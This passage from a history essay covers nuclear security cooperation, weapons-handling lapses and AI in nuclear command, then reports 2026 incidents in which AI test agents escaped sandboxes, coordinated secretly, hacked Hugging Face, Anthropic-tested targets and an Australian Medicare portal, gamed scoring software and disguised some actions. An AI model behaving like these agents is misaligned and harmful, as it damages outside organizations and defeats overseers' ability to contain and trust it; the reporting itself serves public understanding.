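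Kazakhstan had no use for the uranium, and guarding it there would have meant paying for security indefinitely. President Nursultan Nazarbayev agreed to let the Americans remove it, and the Russian government did not object. In October a team of 31 Americans arrived in secret with a portable processing plant. They worked twelve-hour shifts, six days a week, for about a month. The uranium was in about 1,000 old containers, some of it mixed with beryllium, a toxic metal. The team measured each container's contents, heated material that was too damp to ship safely, and repacked everything into 448 steel drums. According to some accounts, the drums held about 4 percent more uranium than the plant's records listed, nearly enough for another bomb.

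In November, Air Force C-5 transports flew the drums nonstop to Delaware, refueling in the air, and trucks took them to Oak Ridge. Factories later diluted the uranium for use in power reactors. Kazakhstan received roughly $25 million in cash and aid, or a little over $1 million for each bomb the uranium could have made.

Few other places could be secured so simply. Russia had hundreds of tons of weapons-usable material at dozens of sites, and meant to keep much of it. Between 1993 and 2013, it diluted 500 tons of uranium from warheads into reactor fuel and sold the fuel to the United States. The remaining material needed better physical security and better records.

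### Fences, scales and salaries

Much of that work began with scientists. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992. He writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) that scientific research is the best place to start because it builds trust. American and Russian physicists ran experiments together for about two years before moving on to protecting plutonium and uranium.

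In a modern system of this kind, fences and alarms slow an outsider, and radiation detectors at the doors catch an employee like Smirnov who carries material out. Instruments measure what is in a sealed container without opening it, and a computerized inventory shows whether anything has gone missing since the last count. Each part covers a weakness in the others. For example, a thief with lead shielding might get past the detector, but the next measurement would show a shortage.

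The other worry was that unpaid weapons scientists might work for another country. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of one of Russia's two weapons laboratories, killed himself after months without enough money to pay his staff. From 1994 an international center in Moscow gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research, and in 1998 the two governments began a program to bring peaceful work to ten formerly secret cities. Hecker calls the civilian products that the Russian state pushed its laboratories to develop "survival theater," enough to get people paid but not enough to keep the most talented. In 2007 Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that more than half of the people paid by one Energy Department program had not claimed any experience with weapons.

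### Did the money help Russia rearm?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington, called the Nunn-Lugar law a wasteful and dangerous illusion. Critics mainly feared that American aid freed Russian money for new weapons. Suppose a treaty requires Russia to destroy 100 missiles, at $1 million each. If Russia would have destroyed them all on time without help, an American payment of $100 million leaves it with $100 million to spend on something else. If Russia would have destroyed only 20, the payment frees $20 million and funds the destruction of 80 missiles that would otherwise remain.

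Critics who argued that the aid freed Russian money for new weapons had a reasonable case about missiles and submarines. The START I treaty obliged Russia to destroy many of them anyway, and Russia was building a new land-based missile by the late 1990s. But the country was so short of money that it would have missed the treaty's deadlines without the aid. The objection is much weaker for uranium and plutonium, because no treaty required Russia to buy door detectors, and its own officials gave them low priority. Congress had also tried to limit the problem by requiring the president to certify that a recipient was committed to investing its own resources in dismantlement and to forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate needs. Most aid came as equipment and contracts, which are harder to divert than cash.

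The law was partly to blame for the slow spending. Congress had let the Pentagon use existing funds but provided no new money, so officials had to take it from programs they already wanted. The law also favored American suppliers. After two years, the Pentagon had spent only a small part of what Congress had authorized. Russian officials complained that American contractors benefited most.

Limited access was harder to fix. Russia would not let Americans into many warhead depots, so much of the fencing the United States had bought for the depots sat in storage for years. The two governments also never agreed on how Americans could confirm that the plutonium stored at Mayak had come from weapons. Russia's refusal was understandable, because measurements precise enough to settle the question might reveal how its warheads worked.

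The program also depended on Russian decisions outside American control. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant to destroy rocket fuel from dismantled missiles. When the plant was ready, Russian officials disclosed that they had already used the fuel to launch satellites. The mistake wasted money but did not reduce safety, since the missiles were gone either way. A written commitment to deliver the fuel would have prevented the waste.

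### How the work with Russia ended

By 2012 Russia could pay for its own security. Lugar went to Moscow that summer to ask for an extension of the agreement. He recalled in an interview with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the foreign ministry was willing to consider one, but defense ministry officials "really wanted the U.S. to wrap things up and move on." The agreement expired in June 2013, and a narrower one that did not include the Russian defense ministry replaced it.

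Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and that December it told the United States that it would end most of the remaining joint work on securing nuclear material inside Russia. Russia no longer needed American money, and the two governments distrusted each other more than before, although the scientists who had worked together for twenty years did not.

### When do rivals share safety technology?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) when a state will help a rival protect its nuclear weapons. He argues that the answer depends partly on how complex the technology is. A state can pass on a simple device by describing it, but a complex one requires tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Specialists from both countries therefore have to meet repeatedly and discuss how real weapons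 work. These meetings require trust because each side may learn something that would help it copy or defeat the other's arsenal.

One of his cases is how the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described these new locks for nuclear weapons in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He explained the principle but not the circuits, and Soviet engineers could use it without meeting an American. It is hard to tell whether they did, because Soviet leaders already had their own reasons for keeping control of warheads in Moscow.

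American experience with four governments compares as follows:

| Recipient | What Americans shared | What they did not share |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | Circuits and hardware |
| Russia, 1992 to 2014 | Transport equipment, security for material, some discussion of warhead accidents | Warhead designs |
| China, 1980s onward | Methods for measuring and guarding material | Coded locks, design of safer warheads |
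| Pakistan, from 2001 | Guard equipment and training | Coded locks |

The Russian case mostly fits Ding's argument. Armored blankets came first and needed little contact between the two sides. Material accounting required Americans and Russians to work in the same buildings, and it spread after scientists from the two countries' laboratories had got to know each other. But the way the work ended suggests that trust between scientists is not enough if their governments lose interest.

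### China asks for locks

In 1982 Harold Agnew, who had once told a sentry in Germany to shoot the bomb, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. He had left Los Alamos by then and went as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, and he took the request to Washington. According to Hecker, Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very shortsighted.

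The treaty was a weak reason to refuse China. It bars nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts China as a nuclear power because China tested a bomb in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. It also forbids handing over control of a weapon, but a lock would have strengthened China's control of its own weapons. American law on nuclear secrets was a more serious obstacle. Either way, officials refused before anyone had tried the sort of contact that Ding considers necessary, so complexity cannot have been the main reason.

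In a 1994 paper, Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that China had built its nuclear weapons mainly to be reliable and relied on procedures to keep them safe. The warheads did not seem to have one-point safety or insensitive high explosive. These features are part of the nuclear design, which makes them much harder to share than a lock. The paper also suggested that Russia might by then have helped China with coded locks.

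Hecker wanted to begin with basic science and work toward warhead safety, as he had in Russia. The State Department restricted the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and six agencies supervised it. Few of the people he wanted to reach worked on those subjects. Hu Side, who headed China's weapons laboratory, later told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees did. The program's high point was a demonstration of a complete system for guarding and counting nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998.

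The program collapsed the next year, when a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, write that the committee also described the exchanges as an intelligence tool. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified design information by espionage and probably used it to guide its own work. But the panel advised against ending scientific contacts, because they could be valuable for safety and control. China's weapons laboratory then cut off contact with the American laboratories.

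In 2004 General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese weapons research, offered to resume cooperation if an American official would state in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, wanted to agree, but he could get officials in Washington to accept only the word "legal," not "beneficial." The Cox report had humiliated Chinese scientists at home, where even their relatives believed the scientists had copied their bombs, and Qian would not drop the condition.

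Civilian work continued. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese teams improved security at 11 facilities with large radioactive sources. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University held workshops with Chinese nuclear experts on terrorism and North Korea. According to Brandt and Hecker, the participants largely avoided worries about technology transfer by studying threats and what a security system should do, rather than the equipment. This way of cooperating needed less trust, much like the one McNaughton had found.

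Hecker, who promoted the program, believes that it greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he admits in the same account that Americans do not know how much the weapons complex adopted. Even friendly contact could reveal little. In October 1994, while Hu was entertaining Hecker in Mianyang, the laboratory conducted a nuclear test without Hecker's knowledge. China says that in its last nuclear test, in July 1996, it demonstrated insensitive explosive in a nuclear device, a safety improvement it made without American help.

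### Pakistan takes the fences

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, detectors and training for the forces that guarded the arsenal. Officials had also debated offering coded locks but decided against it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a stronger objection in this case, because Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998 and does not count as a nuclear power under it.

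Pakistan was wary of such locks anyway. To fit one, American engineers would have needed to know how the warheads worked, and Pakistani officers feared that the hardware might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the warheads. They also kept Americans away from the weapons sites, so the United States could not check how they used much of the equipment. This case fits Ding's argument most closely, because two governments that distrusted each other could still share goggles and fences, though not the locks that might have stopped an insider who was already past the fence.

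## Since the mid-1990s: lapses, reviews and today's alert forces

The US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for a day and a half while the United States was paying for fences and detectors in Pakistan.

### Six warheads leave Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with twelve cruise missiles, six on each of two underwing racks called pylons. Crews at Minot were supposed to have removed all the warheads, but the missiles on one pylon still had theirs. *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, traces the mistake to a change of plan. Maintenance staff had decided to send a different pylon, whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the daily work documents, so crews collected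 the original pylon, which nobody had prepared.

Several people could still have caught the error. The board describes four checks, and DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, from the military's own news service, adds the one by the control center:

| Who | What they were supposed to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage building | Verify what every missile inside contained before any other work began | They did not check properly |
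| Control center | Look up the pylons in a database | Nobody did |
| Towing crew | Verify the missiles' contents | They hitched up the trailer during the first check and never inspected the missiles |
| Aircraft's crew chief | Verify the contents before accepting the load | He did not |
| B-52 crew | Check every missile on both wings | The navigator checked only the right wing, where the missiles were unarmed |

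A crew at Barksdale finally followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then the error had gone unnoticed for 36 hours, according to a Washington Post account quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, and the missiles had sat unguarded for part of that time.

The checks all failed because everyone involved believed the missiles were unarmed, so each check seemed pointless. The rules required the checks even for unarmed missiles, but some crew members did not think "verify" meant looking at the missile.

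Shortcuts had also weakened the procedure over the years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, and crews had begun doing other work during it to save time. Staff at Minot had once marked unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers each time a bomber's weapons changed hands, though it still required one for the warheads of land-based missiles. Inspectors missed the decline, partly because some inspections required a base to prepare only one aircraft.

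The Air Force relieved four commanders and suspended nuclear work at Minot. In 2008 the Pentagon learned that the Air Force had also shipped missile parts to Taiwan by mistake, and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates removed the service's civilian and military heads. The next year the Air Force created Global Strike Command to bring its bombers and land-based missiles back under one headquarters.

The board had blamed part of the decline on the breakup of Strategic Air Command in 1992, which put the bombers under a command that mainly flew fighters. It also found that official panels had been warning of declining attention for at least a decade, with little effect. But it thought the missile force had "remained tightly focused" on its mission.

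### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

That judgment came into question in January 2014, when Air Force investigators looking into illegal drugs found that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sending one another the answers to monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force eventually implicated about 90 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews. Some of them had not cheated but knew about it and said nothing. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores in deciding promotions, so many officers felt they needed 100.

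Nine officers in leadership posts lost their jobs, the base's commander resigned, and the Air Force began grading the tests pass or fail. Nearly all the crews passed when they were retested, so most apparently knew their work. Officers' silence about the cheating was more worrying than the cheating itself, because the two-man rule depends on each officer's willingness to stop or report the other.

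In 2008 General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's study of Minot, told senators that the scope of inspections was "too thin," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Three years later, after more inspections had not solved the problem, the board recommended fewer of them, Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board*. Frequent inspections can expose neglect, but they also give people a reason to hide errors if a single one can end a career.

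Scandals in the Air Force and Navy led Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel to order a wider review in 2014. According to Dodge (2014), the review found a significant gap between the people who operated the nuclear forces and their leaders, and called for a "sustained and effective" response this time.

### A missile into Pakistan

On March 9, 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometers into Pakistan. The missile carried no explosive warhead. It damaged property but killed nobody. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

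An inquiry then blamed people who had not followed standard procedures, and India dismissed three officers in August. The air force later told a court in Delhi that connectors needed for a combat launch were still attached when a launcher's commander committed an unsafe act. If the crew had disconnected them, that physical barrier would have made his error harmless. Pakistan also complained that India had not warned it immediately. An immediate warning could have removed any doubt about whether the missile was the start of an attack.

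The relative calm between the two countries probably helped. In May 2025 they were fighting, and India fired BrahMos missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An accidental launch that week would have looked like part of the attack. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear.

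### Two fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for weaknesses in a nuclear force before an accident exposes them. In 1990, at Senator Sam Nunn's urging, President George H. W. Bush's administration began one under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The review ended in 1992 and produced more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* by Andreasen (2024), who worked on arms control at the White House later in the 1990s.

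The Pentagon has released only a redacted version of the final report. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds good evidence for one major result, the coded controls on missile submarines, which the Navy had long resisted. The work finished in 1996 or 1997.

The committee also considered devices that could stop a weapon after launch, including "active destruct" and "active enable." The names suggest that the first would destroy a missile when it received a signal, while the second would arm it only if it received one. If the signal were lost, a missile with the first device would keep flying toward its target and one with the second would be a dud, so choosing between them would mean favoring one half of the always/never problem. An enemy who learned the destruct signal might also be able to stop a whole attack. Little is public about what the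 committee recommended on these devices or whether the Pentagon acted on it. A paragraph on reducing risks with China is entirely classified.

In the defense act for 2022, Congress ordered a similar review, in which independent advisers would examine the weapons, the communications that control them and the warning systems. NTI's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022) says the review was meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but gives no findings. Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the review uncovered serious faults or whether anyone is fixing them.

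NTI, which lobbied for the second review, has held workshops to encourage similar reviews in China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. A government can carry out such a review without a treaty, inspections or trust in its rivals. It can also keep the results secret, so a review may make its forces safer without reassuring anyone else.

### The forces on alert in 2026

The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. SIPRI estimated in its 2025 yearbook that about 2,100 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian. Outside estimates of each country's usual posture are much less certain for the smaller arsenals:

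| Country | Usual posture in the mid-2020s |
|---|---|
| United States | About 400 land-based missiles and some submarines ready for prompt launch; bombers off alert |
| Russia | Most land-based missiles and some submarines ready for prompt launch; bombers off alert |
| China | Most warheads probably stored apart from missiles, with some now mounted in peacetime |
| France | At least one missile submarine at sea |
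| Britain | One missile submarine at sea, officially at several days' notice to fire |
| India | Most warheads probably stored apart, with some perhaps mounted on missiles |
| Pakistan | Warheads probably stored apart |
| Israel | No official information; warheads probably stored apart |
| North Korea | Alert level unknown; a 2022 law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system |

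New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) writes that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since then. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for treaties like New START.

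The treaty did not limit how quickly either side could launch, so its end did not by itself put more missiles on alert. But the two countries are now free to put more warheads on each missile. A silo with three warheads is a more attractive target than a silo with one, so its owner has more reason to launch early. The countries have also lost the legal basis for the kind of inspections that Blair and his co-authors wanted to use in 1997 to verify de-alerting.

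American launch policy has changed little. For years Congress has used the annual defense act to stop the Pentagon from lowering the alert level of land-based missiles or cutting their number below 400. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026), the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new review of nuclear policy because the 2018 one was sufficient. The government calls its option "launch under attack," meaning that several independent sensors must first confirm an attack. As Su and colleagues point out, the missiles would still launch before any enemy warhead exploded.

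Russia also keeps the option of launching on warning. In November 2024 it broadened its published conditions for nuclear use to include reliable information that a massive attack by aircraft, cruise missiles or drones was crossing its border. The people who run its warning network therefore have more kinds of events to interpret.

China may be making the largest change. The US government says China is moving toward launch on warning, and cites its new missile silos as evidence. A retired Chinese missile officer, Yang Chengjun, wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. China is building radars and satellites that would let it do so. Its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first would not prevent a launch on false warning, because its leaders would believe the enemy had already fired.

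### Where AI could enter

Governments are modernizing these systems just as AI is becoming useful for sorting sensor data and drafting plans. Published accounts differ on how much AI the systems already contain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of specialists, says that AI is already in some components. The two may mean different things by AI, a term that covers both software that sorts messages and software that advises a president, even though the risks are very different.

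| Use | Errors AI might reduce | Errors AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Missing a faint sign of an attack; slow analysis of large amounts of data | Treating an unfamiliar event as an attack, or missing one unlike its training data |
| Planning and advice | Overlooking an option or a conflict between plans | Recommending a confident but mistaken response; leaving out slower or diplomatic options |
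| Communications | Losing a message when part of the network fails | Sending or altering a message wrongly; spreading one error through many systems |
| Maintenance | Missing an early sign that equipment is failing | Overlooking a fault that inspectors no longer look for |

Machine learning is difficult to use for attack warning because engineers have very few examples of real nuclear crises to train a system on, and none of a large nuclear attack. They can invent examples, but then the system learns what its designers imagine an attack would look like. An enemy might also corrupt the data.

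AI could also weaken the protection of having two kinds of sensor. Suppose that in a crisis, confirmation by an independent second sensor would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 17 percent to 99.5 percent. Now suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both sensors and, in half of all false alarms, makes the same mistake with both. Confirmation would then raise the chance only to just under 30 percent, but officers who think the sensors are independent would still believe an attack was almost certain.

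The most common argument for using AI in warning systems is that it could save time. If software cuts the analysis of an alarm from five minutes to one, a president could have four more minutes to decide. But commanders might launch sooner instead. A speaker at the Federation's meeting argued that delay is useful because diplomats can use it to calm a crisis.

AI outside the nuclear system can also affect a decision. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many other networks feed into them. Shanahan describes intelligence software and language models whose conclusions end up in a briefing without anyone saying where they came from. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. A president would then know to ask harder questions, though there may be no time once an alarm begins.

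### What "human control" leaves open

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, although their paper did not mention AI. The same three countries and Pakistan endorsed a 2024 document from an international summit on military AI that calls for human control and involvement. American law for 2025 includes a provision on keeping a person in the loop.

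These commitments differ in what they cover. If AI detected an attack, estimated its size and recommended a response, and the president approved it, the president would still be making the decision. That would satisfy the 2024 statement but might break the 2022 promise, depending on which steps count as "critical to informing" the decision. The State Department drafted similar wording for its political declaration on military AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

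Governments have not agreed on what control means either. A person "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. In both cases, the person may lack the time or information to challenge the machine's output. People under pressure also tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgment, which is called automation bias.

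Such promises are hard to verify. Kimball proposes regular reports by military officials, independent audits and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading toward nuclear use. Auditors could establish whether software can send a launch order, but they would find it much harder to establish how far a commander relied on a computer's advice.

### A ceiling on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose judging a system by its risk rather than by whether a person is involved. They suggest, for example, that countries keep the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million a year. They base this approach on the regulation of nuclear power plants. In 1986 American regulators set a limit of one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, and operators have some freedom in how they meet such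 goals.

To estimate the risk of a launch, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with an error and follows each way it could be caught or missed. In an invented example, AI produces one serious false report of an attack each year. Backup systems miss one such report in 100, operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, and senior officers miss one in 100 after that. The president then orders a launch in one case out of ten. The yearly risk is

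1 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

This just meets the ceiling. But if the operators and senior officers all look at the same convincing display, each group might miss half of the errors that reach it. The risk would then be one in 4,000 a year, or 2,500 times the ceiling. Several checks at Minot failed in much the same way, because people shared a false belief.

Nobody could confirm the lower figure from experience. As with weapons in fires, a record without failures supports only a weak upper limit on the risk, and establishing a limit of one in 10 million would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Analysts can test the software far more often than that, but they cannot test how a president and his advisers would behave in millions of real crises. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organizational failures poorly and that governments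 may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They still think the attempt would be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

The method is more promising for comparing designs. Analysts might show that one arrangement gives a false report fewer chances to spread than another, even if they cannot estimate the total risk of either. Such a comparison is enough to judge whether a design meets Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war.

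### Is AI launching weapons the wrong fear?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers pay too much attention to machines launching weapons. It discusses a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, but doubts that any leader would give a model that choice, because elected leaders would face a public outcry and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Armies mainly want AI to find moving targets in conventional war, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

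According to the article, the greater danger is what AI may lead people to do. Governments that fear falling permanently behind may race to build weapons they do not understand. Faked images and mistaken analysis may mislead leaders. AI-guided hypersonic missiles, which can maneuver around radars, may cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This last claim is too general, since satellites can still detect the launch of the rockets that carry many of these missiles, although the missiles' targets are harder to predict.

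AI could also make leaders afraid of losing their weapons in a first strike. If it helped an enemy find submarines or mobile missiles, a country that had felt able to wait before retaliating might adopt launch on warning. Its leaders would still make every decision themselves, but with less time and more reason to act on a false alarm.

The article makes a persuasive case that no government is likely to let a language model decide whether to start a nuclear war. Its claim that leaders will never give up this decision is less convincing. President Eisenhower gave some of his authority to commanders because he feared an attack might kill him before he could respond, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter for a similar reason. A government with a small arsenal and only minutes of warning might one day see automation as its best protection against the same danger.

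## 2023 to 2026: AI developers and governments face hazards from their own systems

While governments were promising to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, leading AI companies were warning that people might lose control of AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but all three companies continued to build more capable systems.

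### Loss of control on the official agenda

Officials more often discuss two other dangers, which are misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm, such as writing malicious software, and the possibility that a rival country will get better systems first. In a loss of control, a system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop or correct it, which can happen without any criminal or rival being involved.

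An executive order by President Biden in October 2023 recognized the difference between misuse of AI and loss of human control over it. The order required developers to report on certain very capable models, which it defined partly by three dangers. Two of them, help with making weapons of mass destruction and powerful cyberattacks, were mainly about misuse. The third was that a model could evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

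Days after Biden's order, 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The declaration named both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" as sources of serious risk. A British government paper for the summit described two ways people could lose control of AI: they might hand over more and more decisions to it, or AI systems might work to reduce human influence. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee warned that future systems might copy themselves, acquire resources and try to take control from people.

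These documents described a future danger and left most of the work of managing it to the developers, who wrote their own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, compares early versions of those rules. Under these policies, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, usually judges for itself whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and stops developing or deploying the model if they are not.

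In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. The group said OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against misbehavior that the company's own policy required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

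To find out how well a model can hack, a developer removes some of its safeguards and gives it hacking tasks inside a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to be cut off from the outside world. In July 2026 OpenAI was running such tests on agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Some agents ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and others ran on a research model of comparable scale, which OpenAI (2026) says was mainly responsible for what followed.

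According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got onto the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and downloaded four private collections of its code.

Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network, where agents were still gaining new access. OpenAI's investigators connected the two cases on July 20, when they found that the company's agents held passwords stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that this public disclosure came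 five days after Hugging Face's.

Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it disclosed its role quickly. It had been much slower to act on earlier signs of trouble, which its report lists:

- On May 8 an agent that could not reach the files it needed tried to get around the restriction.
- By May 26 agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at around that time.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
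- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed hacking tests on July 7, and agents got out again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company says that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight." Hindsight is a reasonable defense for May 8, when a single failed attempt could have looked like a curiosity. It is a weaker defense for late May, when an internal team had seen unauthorized internet access, and weaker still for July 5, when responders knew that agents under test had taken over part of the company's network. The responders repaired particular flaws, but the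 agents could look for others.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had created, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and transcripts show that some recognized it was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

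Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says the agents wanted solutions from Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce a correct answer to any task, but they wrongly believed the software would also check how they had obtained it.

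That evidence supports the outside investigators' explanation, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. Some may have been looking for solutions before news of the method spread. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They could not read all of the more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that agents had successfully disguised, all on a small scale.

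OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the outside reviewers' report. The reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They also acknowledge making some editorial decisions partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Their assignment did not cover the earlier incidents during training or the company's response, so nobody independent has confirmed OpenAI's account of the missed warnings.

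OpenAI argues that the agents in its products are much safer than those in the test. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven of the 700 agents would still have joined the attack, though so few might not have organized one.

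### Anthropic's three breaches

According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests. The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic said all three involved the same configuration mistake by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had resolved the problem and was writing new standards for safe testing.

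A configuration mistake can explain how the models reached real companies, but not why they attacked them. If a model mistook a real company for a practice target, it was doing what its testers had asked, and a correct setup would have prevented the harm. But if the model could tell that the company was real, a correct setup would only have kept testers from discovering that it was willing to attack one.

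### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation that did not test hacking. The agent failed to get nonpublic data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance program.

Papers that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November give the dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from them:

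| Period in 2026 | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | up to 54 | OpenAI had not noticed the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 or slightly more | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| September 10 to 24 | 14 | The Australian government had OpenAI's email but had not told the public |

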